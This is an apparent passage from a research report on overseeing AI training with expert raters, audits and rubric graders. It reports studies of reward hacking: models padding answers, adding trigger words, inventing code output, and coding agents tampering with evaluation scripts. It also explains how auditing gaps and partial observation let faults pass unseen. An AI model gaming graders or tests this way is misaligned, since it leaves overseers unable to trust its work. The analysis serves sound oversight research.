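Other work favours easier problems. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports gains of up to 12.1% on maths tests using labels for only 10% of the data, all of them for easy problems, and some of the benefit extended to science questions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that easy and medium problems gave the strongest and most stable improvements, while very hard ones sometimes damaged abilities the model already had. Some of this conflict probably comes from different meanings of "hard". Training reinforces correct answers, so a model can learn from a problem that it solves one time in five but not from one that it never solves.

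*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) has the most useful comparison for a developer choosing where to spend expert time, because it varied both the quality of the grading and the difficulty of checking the answers. When a simple rule-based program did the grading, training on hard-to-check answers gave a lower score (35.7) than training on easy-to-check ones (39.6), because the program made more mistakes grading the hard-to-check answers. When a language model did the grading, training on hard-to-check answers gave the higher score, 43.4 compared with 41.2. Expert time is therefore worth spending on difficult outputs if the judgements are accurate enough. Otherwise, it may be better spent on easier outputs that experts can judge accurately.

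All these studies measure whether ability carries over, and the researchers had the right answers to the hard questions. A developer relying on transfer for oversight also needs honesty to carry over. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this. One method trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger. The paper then used the probe to judge solutions to maths problems and other harder material, and compared it with methods that need no human labels.

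The methods often detected something other than truth. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method followed the statement's political leaning instead. With the larger of two models, the probe trained on number comparisons was good at separating malicious computer commands from safe ones, scoring 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the smaller model, it scored only 0.67. No method was reliable across all the tests. Canavan and colleagues warn that on a real task with no answer key, a developer might not notice such a failure until it caused serious harm.

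Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that a developer can't measure how well training has carried over to a task if it can't evaluate performance on that task. The developer would need either a theory good enough to predict the result or a better way of judging the task. They expect better human judging, including careful selection of judges and structured deliberation, to be insufficient because human judgement is fundamentally limited.

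That conclusion rests on argument rather than an experiment on improved judges. It also concerns AI systems that do alignment research, where a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. In many commercial uses, complaints and failed products will eventually expose mistakes the raters missed, and the developer can retrain the system.

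### Audits and penalties

Auditing a small sample of outputs might also deter faults, if the model loses a lot of reward whenever an auditor catches one. Saunders proposed this in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* as an answer to Christiano's informed oversight problem. The overseer needs a method that catches forbidden actions at least occasionally, and sets the penalty in inverse proportion to the chance of catching them. The principle comes from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that punishment must increase "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty".

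Saunders gives the example of a model that writes an essay using a library too large for the overseer to read. The overseer checks for copying by comparing the essay with a few books picked at random. Most copied essays will pass, but sometimes the selection will include the source. If the penalty on those occasions is large enough, the model can expect a lower reward from copying than from writing an original essay.

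To see how large the penalty must be, suppose that the developer audits a share $q$ of outputs, and that a faulty output earns $g$ more reward than an honest one if nobody catches it. An audit catches a real fault with probability $d$ and wrongly flags an honest output with probability $e$. In either case the model loses $L$. On average, a faulty output gains $g$ and loses $qdL$, while an honest one loses $qeL$. Honest work therefore pays better when

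$$q(d - e)L > g$$

Suppose auditors check 5% of outputs and raise no false alarms. If they catch 80% of the faults in those outputs, the penalty must be more than 25 times the gain, and if they catch 8%, it must be more than 250 times the gain. If they catch none, no penalty is large enough.

False alarms make the problem worse. If the auditors who catch 8% of faults also flag 5% of honest outputs, the penalty has to exceed 667 times the gain, and an honest output then loses more to false alarms, on average, than a fault would have gained. Saunders notes that under such a penalty, a model that can't be sure whether it is accidentally repeating an existing book would do better to write about an obscure blog post than about Shakespeare, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. The penalty also pushes the model towards the faults that auditors are least likely to detect.

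The inequality assumes that a larger penalty has a proportionally larger effect on training, which is false for some common methods. Tan and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at each task. The algorithm converts each attempt's reward $r_i$ into a training signal

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group of attempts. A larger penalty increases the standard deviation as well, so much of its effect cancels out. If one of eight attempts incurs the penalty and the rest earn about the same reward, the penalised attempt gets a signal of about −2.6 whether $L$ is 25 or 250 times $g$.

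The division also magnifies small gains. Suppose that four of the eight attempts contain the same fault and that their rewards differ in no other way. With a 5% audit rate and 80% detection, auditors catch nothing in about 85% of such groups, and training then reinforces the faulty attempts at full strength, however small $g$ is. Averaged over all groups, training still reinforces the fault, whatever the penalty. This case is extreme, because other differences in reward would normally dilute the gain. A developer could also choose another algorithm. But with this kind of training, auditing more often may work where raising the penalty doesn't.

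Large penalties also tempt developers to audit less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses a game theory result called the paradox of penalties. An auditor who finds audits costly will do just enough of them that the other side gains nothing from a violation. When the penalty rises, fewer audits are enough, so the auditor cuts back and violations continue at the same rate. In the example above, a developer that raised the penalty from 25 to 250 times the gain could cut its audit rate from 5% to 0.5% and, in theory, keep the same deterrent. But it would have a tenth as many chances to find unanticipated kinds of fault. Committing to an audit rate in advance avoids this problem.

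Another way to save money is to audit only the outputs that look suspicious. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compared random audits with audits of outputs on which two automatic scores disagreed by more than a set amount. Each audit added a more trusted score to the training. The two approaches improved the model about equally per audit. But the targeted audits gave the model a threshold to stay under, and an estimated extra 3.7% of outputs fell just below it, though the true figure could be close to zero. Disagreement between the two scores also grew during training, so the targeted scheme audited 8.2% of outputs instead of the planned 5%, while the cost of random audits stayed fixed.

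### What a clean sample can establish

A developer may also want to use audits to estimate how common a fault is. Suppose that a share $p$ of outputs contain it and that auditors check $n$ random outputs without finding one. The chance of such a clean result is $(1 - pd)^n$, or approximately $e^{-npd}$, which falls to 5% when $npd$ is about 3. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that

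$$p < \frac{3}{nd}$$

If the example budget is spent on 1,250 eight-hour audits, each with an 80% chance of catching the fault, and none finds it, the fault's rate is below 0.3%, or one in 333. If the budget is spent on ten-minute audits, each with only an 8% chance of catching the fault, and none finds it, the rate is below one in 1,600. The quick audits give a lower limit because there are 48 times as many of them, while each is a tenth as likely to catch the fault. Similarly, doubling the audit rate deters as much as doubling the detection rate. On these numbers, long audits are better only if quick ones catch less than about 1.7% of faults.

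This comparison favors quick audits by leaving out false alarms. If the audits wrongly flag 1% of outputs, experts have to recheck all 600. At eight hours each, these rechecks would use nearly half the original budget.

A more serious problem is that an average detection rate can hide large differences between faults. Quick auditors who catch 8% of all faults might catch every misquoted figure and never notice a fabricated analysis. For fabricated analyses, $d$ would then be zero, and even 60,000 quick audits could not be used to estimate how often they occur. An expert who spends eight hours rerunning each analysis might catch most of the fabricated ones. The best reason to spend more time on fewer outputs is to detect faults that quick audits always miss.

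Neither kind of audit can rule out very rare faults at a reasonable price. To show that a fault occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 outputs, auditors who catch 80% of cases would need to audit 375,000 outputs without finding it. At eight hours each, the audits would take 3 million hours and cost $333 million.

The bound also depends on knowing $d$. A developer can estimate it by planting faults and counting how many the auditors find, but can only plant faults that somebody has thought of. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple example of a check that misses some errors entirely. A small model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was right about those two digits and wrong about the earlier ones. During training, the model's reward rose while the share of fully correct answers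 fell. Applying the same check to more answers would not have exposed the problem, because the errors were in digits it didn't cover.

Human experts have less obvious blind spots, but the same arithmetic applies to them. A clean sample puts an upper bound on $pd$, the rate of faults that the auditors would catch, but gives no evidence about faults that no expert would see, for which $d$ is zero. Sampling can therefore save a developer a great deal of money, but only on faults that an expert can see.

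## Turning expert judgement into rubrics

Experts can check only a sample of a model's outputs, but training needs a score for every one. A rubric lets an AI grader apply an expert's standards to the rest.

### From criteria to a reward

For each prompt, an expert writes criteria that a grader can answer with yes or no, and gives each one a weight. Desirable features have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. During training, the AI grader reads each output and marks which criteria hold. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn these marks into a reward with the formula

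$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. An output earns points for each desirable feature it has and each undesirable one it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The table adapts four of the rubric's 16 criteria, with invented weights and an invented answer.

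| Criterion | Weight | Holds? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 | 10 | yes | 10 |
| Gives the peak as ages 2 to 3 | 6 | yes | 6 |
| Explains the role of loose ligaments | 4 | no | 0 |
| Includes unrelated details about treatment | −5 | yes | 0 |

The answer earns 16 of 25 points, a reward of 0.64. Explaining the role of ligaments would raise this to 0.80, and cutting the treatment details would raise it to 0.84. Adding a false claim that the injury usually causes lasting damage would leave the reward at 0.64, because no criterion covers it.

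The full rubric, which an AI system generated, also has some odd requirements. The answer must be brief and direct, yet include a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

### What an expert hour buys

The main attraction of rubrics is their low cost. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run that used about seven expert-checked criteria per prompt and a cheap Google model as the grader. Grading some 12,800 outputs cost about $12, or a tenth of a cent each, compared with $18.50 for a ten-minute expert judgement.

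The number of outputs that can be graded from an hour of expert work depends on how many prompts the rubric covers. Each of Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics applied to one prompt. Training went through the prompts five times and sampled 16 answers per prompt each time, so each rubric was used to grade 80 answers. If an expert needs an hour to write such a rubric, it would have to be reused in many training runs to grade thousands of outputs.

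Experts' work covers far more outputs when one rubric fits every prompt. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite questions from a public dataset as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria. An AI grader then applied these criteria to eight rewrites of each of 79,000 questions, or 632,000 rewrites in total. If each expert grade took ten minutes, the AI grader graded about 38,000 rewrites for each hour of expert grading.

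This works when the same qualities matter for every prompt, as they do for search queries. For medical and science questions, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) found that a fixed list of generic criteria, such as concision, did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

Experts may not have to write the criteria themselves. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on some of the conversations in HealthBench and tested it on others. The model scored 34.8% when trained with the physicians' rubrics and 35.9% with rubrics that an AI system wrote from a reference answer. When the AI system wrote the rubrics without the reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. An expert may therefore be able to supply most of the necessary knowledge by writing a good answer instead of a list of criteria.

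Other evidence favours rubrics written by humans. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) found that human-written rubrics gave better results than AI-written ones on seven of nine measures. AI-written rubrics have improved since then. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports a method whose scores align 9% better with expert-rubric scores than the scores from the best earlier method.

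### Errors by the grader

A rubric can fail because the grader credits a criterion that the output doesn't meet, or because the criteria leave out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data, designed an experiment to separate these problems.

They trained a small, seven-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts, using automatically generated rubrics from the RubricHub collection. In each subject, one training run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not affect training. On answers from the untrained model, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine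 and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the grader had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

Late in training, most of the new credit from the weak grader was for things the panel judged to be missing. That share may have risen partly because the model had fewer real improvements left to make, rather than because it was exploiting the grader more. But in medicine, the panel's score fell from 0.38 at step 250 to 0.36 at step 450, while the weak grader's score kept rising. Models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase in false credit.

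The figures for the strong grader are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with human experts on about 3,200 marked criteria per subject. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong grader 80, and the weak grader about 75. By this measure the panel was no better than the strong grader, so some of the 15–28% may be ordinary disagreement. But counting only unanimous rejections probably misses some false credits.

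Mahmoud and colleagues also examined why the graders went wrong. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of 53,447 false credits, and the descriptions fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Partial credit (36%).** The grader accepted part of a requirement, such as one end of an age range when the criterion asked for both.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The grader credited something that the answer only implied, such as a reason for its advice that it never gave.
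- **Near misses (29%).** The grader accepted a related idea, or a general mention of the topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind of error was nearly the same. Using a better grader therefore made these errors rarer without eliminating any kind.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a weakness in the reward by adding a bonus for answers with a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight settings the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. With the self-praise bonus, a model trained on health conversations fell from 42.8 to 36.1 on HealthBench, while the same training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. Natural biases are usually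 subtler than a fixed bonus, so these timings are only a rough guide to when a model would exploit them.

Developers who use their own models as graders face another bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that a grader can be over 50% more likely to wrongly mark a criterion as met when it wrote the output itself, even when a program could check the criterion. In medical question answering, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that seven of eight AI judges favoured their own answers when they had no rubric. Better criteria therefore probably won't remove the bias.

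### Gaps in the rubric

To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model they had trained with the strong grader. When the panel of three models used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
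|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The criteria may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should include. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

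Under such a rubric, an extra claim earns points if it matches a criterion and usually loses none if it is false. If a tenth of a model's claims are wrong, an answer with 10 claims contains one error on average and an answer with 30 contains three, but the longer answer will probably meet more criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' data fit this account. When answers met more of the criteria that reward including something, they contained more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim to have shown the cause.

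The panel's preference for the original model also depended partly on the judges' instructions. Even without a rubric, the judges had to count false claims, penalise padding and prefer a short accurate answer to a longer list with several errors. Judges told to value thoroughness might have preferred the trained model more often. The panel consisted of AI models, so its ratings can't establish what doctors or patients would prefer.

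Expert-written rubrics might have fewer gaps. In HealthBench, 22.5% of the weight in the physicians' criteria goes to avoiding errors and unwanted content. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the same models on HealthBench prompts, the overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. But they hadn't trained the model on the physicians' rubrics, so their comparison doesn't show whether doing so would have prevented the decline. Gunjal and colleagues did train models on physicians' rubrics, but they measured success with the same kind of rubric.

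The best evidence from human evaluation is more favourable. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that an AI system had extracted from published papers. Early runs produced much longer plans, so the researchers penalised plans that exceeded a strict length limit. Machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of research goals and approved 84% of the rubric criteria. This suggests that a developer can prevent at least some of the damage by limiting length, although the experts judged only the plans, without seeing whether the research would have worked.

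### Remedies and their measured effects

Yang and colleagues noticed that a model can learn a trick, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, that satisfies a criterion like "well-organized" regardless of the content. One remedy is their method, Rubric Dropout, which ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so no trick earns a reward every time. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

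Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters and measured quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader that cost 20 times as much as the one used in training. Late in training, dropout improved scores by 2.1 to 7.0 percentage points on new science questions and by 0 to 3.0 points on new medical questions. The largest medical gain, from 23.2% without dropout to 26.2% with it, may have been luck, because a second run with dropout scored 23.1%. They ran almost every other setting only once.

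Dropout mostly slowed the decline in quality instead of preventing it. In science, the largest model's score from the stronger grader fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The peaks were similar (67.5% and 69.8%), so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would get most of the benefit without dropout. Removing similar criteria together worked better, adding another 0.8 to 2.8 points. But dropout only changes how often existing criteria count, so it can't supply one that the rubric's author left out.

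Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test for when to stop training that needs no outside grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer measures how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. When this likelihood stops rising, training has probably stopped helping. In all four main runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

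Another approach is to add criteria as new faults appear. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, an AI model compares answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version and turns the differences into new criteria. In one of their examples, the question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the original rubric only requires an answer to mention that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds irrelevant chemistry still gets full marks, but comparing it with a more focused answer can expose the problem.

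They also derive a limit on how far a gap in the rubric can misdirect training:

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le C\, \lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the direction in which the complete set of criteria would push the model, $g_R$ is the direction in which the actual rubric pushes it, $C$ depends on the model, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit, but a developer can't calculate the limit without knowing which criteria are missing.

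On AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, the added criteria raised the model's win rate from 46.4% to as much as 55.0%. Much of this gain came from longer answers. After a correction for length, the win rate rose from 28.0% to at most 31.5%. On GPQA's science questions, which have known answers, accuracy rose from 36.2% to at most 38.1%.

Revising a rubric can also keep it useful as the model improves. Once every attempt meets a criterion, the model can learn nothing more from it. *RARE* (2026) found that many initial criteria reached this point during training. In a direct comparison, a revised rubric's advantage over the original grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20.

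Automatic revision is least suited to factual errors. Rezaei and colleagues instruct the AI model to base new criteria only on the answers it is shown. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) goes further and tells the model to ignore any fault that takes outside knowledge to confirm, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. This keeps the model from inventing faults, but it also excludes the errors an expert is best placed to catch.

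Bansal and colleagues kept experts more closely involved. Before training, they checked the AI grader's scores against the experts' grades. They then combined those scores with an automatic measure of whether a search found the answer. With the original questions, one of the top three search results contained the answer 71.9% of the time. Training on the automatic measure alone didn't change that rate, but adding the rubric raised it to 74.0%. Two AI judges that hadn't seen the rubric also rated the final answers slightly higher.

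This is a small gain on one task, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. But the success rate came from comparing search results with known answers, so a model couldn't raise it just by scoring well with the grader. Bansal and colleagues warn that a blind spot shared by a few experts can spread to everything the rubric grades.

### Whether a rubric is still human feedback

When an AI grader applies a rubric, no person judges the output, so the method isn't direct human feedback. It also isn't recursive oversight in the usual sense, because the grader replaces the human judge, whereas an AI critic would help one. Experts can apply a rubric by hand, as they did in EuroExec, but then the rubric saves them little work.

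An expert-written rubric is most like an ordinary reward model, which also applies human standards to outputs that nobody has checked. But raters who train a reward model judge actual outputs and can mark down faults that nobody predicted, while an expert who writes a rubric in advance has to predict them.

An expert who writes a general criterion, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", doesn't have to predict each error. But the grader then has to decide which statements are incorrect, so the grading is limited by the grader's medical knowledge and uses little of the expert's.

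The practical position therefore relies on AI judgement more than it may appear to. Mahmoud and colleagues addressed grader error with a stronger AI grader, which was easy to find because they were training a small model. A developer training the most capable model available may have no stronger grader. A weaker one may still be good enough, because checking a specific criterion is often easier than writing the answer. Goel and colleagues got their results by grading with a copy of the model from before they trained it.

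Experts could also stay involved after writing the rubric. They could read a sample of high-scoring outputs without consulting the rubric, then add a criterion for each new fault they find. The rubric would then reflect their reactions to real outputs, which a fixed rubric lacks, but this would take more of their time.

Some faults, such as citing trials the model never read, would still be hidden because they leave no trace in the text. An expert can partly address this by requiring evidence, such as the code and data behind an analysis, so that a grader or auditor can rerun it.

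## Why a fixed rater falls behind as models improve

Expertise, time and rubrics all raise the level at which people can judge a model's outputs. But that level doesn't rise by itself when the model improves, which is where the argument against relying on better raters starts.

### The argument step by step

1. A capable model has information that the rater lacks. It may have learned more about the subject, or it may have information about how it produced this particular output.
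2. Some of that information bears on whether the output is good. For example, a coding model may be able to tell that its fix fails on an unusual input.
3. The reward depends on what the rater approves. Two outputs that look equally good to the rater earn the same reward, even if the model can tell that one is worse.
4. Training therefore does nothing to discourage faults that the rater misses, and it encourages them whenever they make approval easier to get.

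As the model improves, it has more information that the rater lacks, while a fixed rater catches only the faults they could catch before.

As with the partial Sudoku, the third step applies even to a rater who is smarter than the model. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, adds the example of a developer who wants cat pictures with no hidden messages. An overseer who can't detect such messages has to give the same score to pictures with and without them.

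Asking the model for evidence helps only when the model can prove that its output is good. Another of Arbital's examples uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the developer wants a string made by applying the function to an input that starts with 111. The overseer can't tell whether a string qualifies, but the model can prove it by revealing the input. If the developer wants a string that was *not* made this way, the model has no short proof that a string qualifies. It can prove only that a string is faulty, by revealing the input, so the developer still has Christiano's problem of getting the model to report evidence against its own work.

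The fourth step is the most open to dispute. The first three steps show that a rater's feedback can't correct certain faults, but not that training makes those faults more common. Whether training does so depends on how often raters approve faulty work compared with good work.

### Two measures of the gap

Suppose that a share $a$ of a model's outputs are correct. With a correct-approval rate of $t$ and a false-approval rate of $f$, a share $at$ of all outputs are correct and approved, and a share $(1-a)f$ are wrong and approved. The odds that an approved output is wrong are

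$$\frac{1-a}{a}\cdot\frac{f}{t}$$

The first fraction falls as the model makes fewer mistakes, while the second rises if the remaining mistakes are harder to catch. The table uses invented numbers to compare two models.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs ($a$) | 60% | 90% |
| Correct outputs that raters approve ($t$) | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approve ($f$) | 30% | 60% |
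| Wrong share of approved outputs | 18% | 7% |
| Difference between the approval rates ($t-f$) | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A supporter of the practical position can rightly say that approved outputs contain far fewer errors than they used to, and an opponent can rightly say that each error is now twice as likely to get past the raters. The improvement came from the model, not from the review. Review cut the share of wrong outputs from 40% to 18% with the earlier model, but only from 10% to 7% with the later one.

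Approved outputs can also get worse as the model improves, and this is more likely when the raters start out very good. If $f$ goes from 5% to 40% and the other numbers stay as they are, the share of approved outputs that are wrong rises from 3.6% to 4.7%, even though the later model makes a quarter as many mistakes.

The difference $t-f$ matters for training because it is the average gap in reward between a correct output and a wrong one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive its effect for GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. If $p$ is the share of wrong outputs, $s$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then

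$$\frac{dp}{ds} = -\eta\,\frac{t-f}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When $t-f$ is positive, wrong outputs die out, and a smaller difference only slows this. When it is zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong outputs, and when it is negative, wrong outputs take over. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary when they added random errors to the rewards of a three-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python.

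For the models in the table, the formula implies that training removes errors about ten times more slowly from the later model. Most of the slowdown occurs because the later model has fewer errors left to learn from. The rise in $f$ slows training by a factor of slightly less than two, and a developer could make up for that by training longer.

There is some direct evidence that $f$ rises as models improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. In mathematics, one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B, so $f$ rose from 32% to 83%. Meanwhile, $t$ was generally high and rose slightly with stronger models. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong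 at least once, so the rise in $f$ isn't explained by the stronger model failing on different problems.

The weak models often contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while the strong ones tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. The gap widened even though nobody had trained the strong models to fool the judges. If $t$ is the same for both models and the weaker one is right half the time, the stronger one must be right more than 72% of the time for its approved answers to contain a smaller share of errors.

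Harder problems instead led the judges to approve fewer of the correct solutions, partly because the judges tended to work out their own answer for comparison and got it wrong. Such mistakes appeared in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. A developer who gives a stronger model harder work may therefore see $t$ fall while $f$ rises. The judges were AI models, though, and people may make different mistakes.

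### When training starts to favour errors

As with audits, a single average can hide large differences between kinds of error. Let $f_k$ be the share of wrong outputs of kind $k$ that raters approve. Training makes an output more common if it earns more than the average reward, so the kind with the highest approval rate eventually wins. Training therefore pushes towards misleading outputs once

$$f_k > t$$

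for some kind of error that the model can reach.

This can happen while the average looks healthy. Suppose that a model's outputs start out like this:

| Output | Share at the start | Raters approve |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 90% |
| Ordinary errors | 39% | 28% |
| Persuasive errors | 1% | 98% |

The average false-approval rate is about 30%, as for the earlier model. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of output by $e$ raised to its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Ordinary errors soon disappear, and after eight rounds about 96.5% of outputs are correct. Accuracy then falls to 92% by round 20 and about 50% by round 51, while the approval rate keeps rising.

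Rad and colleagues' rule still holds at every point in this example. Accuracy peaks when persuasive errors make up enough of the remaining errors to raise the average $f$ to $t$. But a developer who measured $f$ before training would not have predicted this peak.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of failure on purpose in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and built particular errors into the program that checked the answers. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format also only slowed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

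Consistent false approvals did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, it was approving almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models began their answers with it, kept doing mostly sound arithmetic, and levelled off below their potential. When the word was "python", they began writing code and making up its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. For the sum above, one of them gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Models could collapse even when the false-approval rate started very low. In one comparison, the errors that caused collapse had a lower overall rate than those that caused only a plateau.

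The "python" result also shows that the tipping condition needs a refinement. This checker never rejected a correct answer, so $t$ was 100% and no error could beat it. But a model can't simply choose to be correct. It can make an honest attempt, which raters approve with probability

$$at + (1-a)f$$

where $f$ now refers to honest mistakes. A trick pays if raters approve it more often than that. For the two models in the first table, the figures are 66% and 87%, so a trick that works 70% of the time would pay for the earlier model but not for the later one. This helps the practical position, because on any given task a better model has less to gain from faking. It helps less if the developer keeps moving on to harder tasks, where honest attempts often fail again.

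Only some of the tricks that real coding agents use pass this test. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviews what the Qwen developers' own agents did while fixing bugs. The agents passed the tests in 60% of all attempts, 72% of attempts in which they had tracked down the existing solution, and only 41% of attempts in which they had tampered with the evaluation scripts. These are correlations, and agents may be more likely to tamper when a task is already going badly. Still, training on these results would tend to reinforce looking up the solution and discourage tampering.

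*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence against the fourth step. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting the data, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, five times with each of two sets of tests. One set had about three tests per task and let some wrong programs through, always the same ones. The other had about 105 per task. After 400 steps, the models trained on the weaker set scored only 0.20 percentage points lower on new tasks than those trained on the larger set, and the data ruled out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The weaker set did reward real mistakes, since about 48% of the 2,821 false approvals that Zhang checked were for plainly wrong code. But these approvals didn't become more common during training, and the untrained models were already making the same errors.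 Experiments with two other small models gave broadly similar results.

These results probably differ from Egashira and colleagues' because some tricks generalise more easily than others. A model that learns to write "Certainly" can use it on every problem, while an incorrect program that happens to pass three weak tests is useful for only one task. If so, errors that a rater misses at random may do little harm, but a consistent weakness, such as a liking for confident prose, may do a lot. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training, and neither study used human raters. Studies such as Wen and colleagues' test the argument more directly, because they measure whether training a model makes people approve more of its errors.

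### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can also fall behind because they don't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses a rater who is competent and wants the right things but sees only a partial record, such as a log. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the work by its expected value under that belief.

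Standard RLHF treats these judgements as if the rater had seen everything, so training maximises how good the work looks. Let $J$ be the true average value of the model's behaviour, $J_{\text{obs}}$ the value it appears to have, $E^+$ the average amount by which the rater overestimates it, and $E^-$ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

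If training replaces the best behaviour with something that is worse but looks better to the rater, then the rater's average overestimation ($E^+$) has gone up or their average underestimation ($E^-$) has gone down. Lang and colleagues use this to prove that at least one of two failures always occurs. In *deceptive inflation*, the model looks better because the rater overestimates it more. In *overjustification*, the model gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less. Neither requires an intention to deceive. When raters only approve or reject outputs, $E^+$ is the share of all outputs that are wrong and approved, or $(1-a)f$, where $a$ is the share of outputs that are correct and $f$ is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve.

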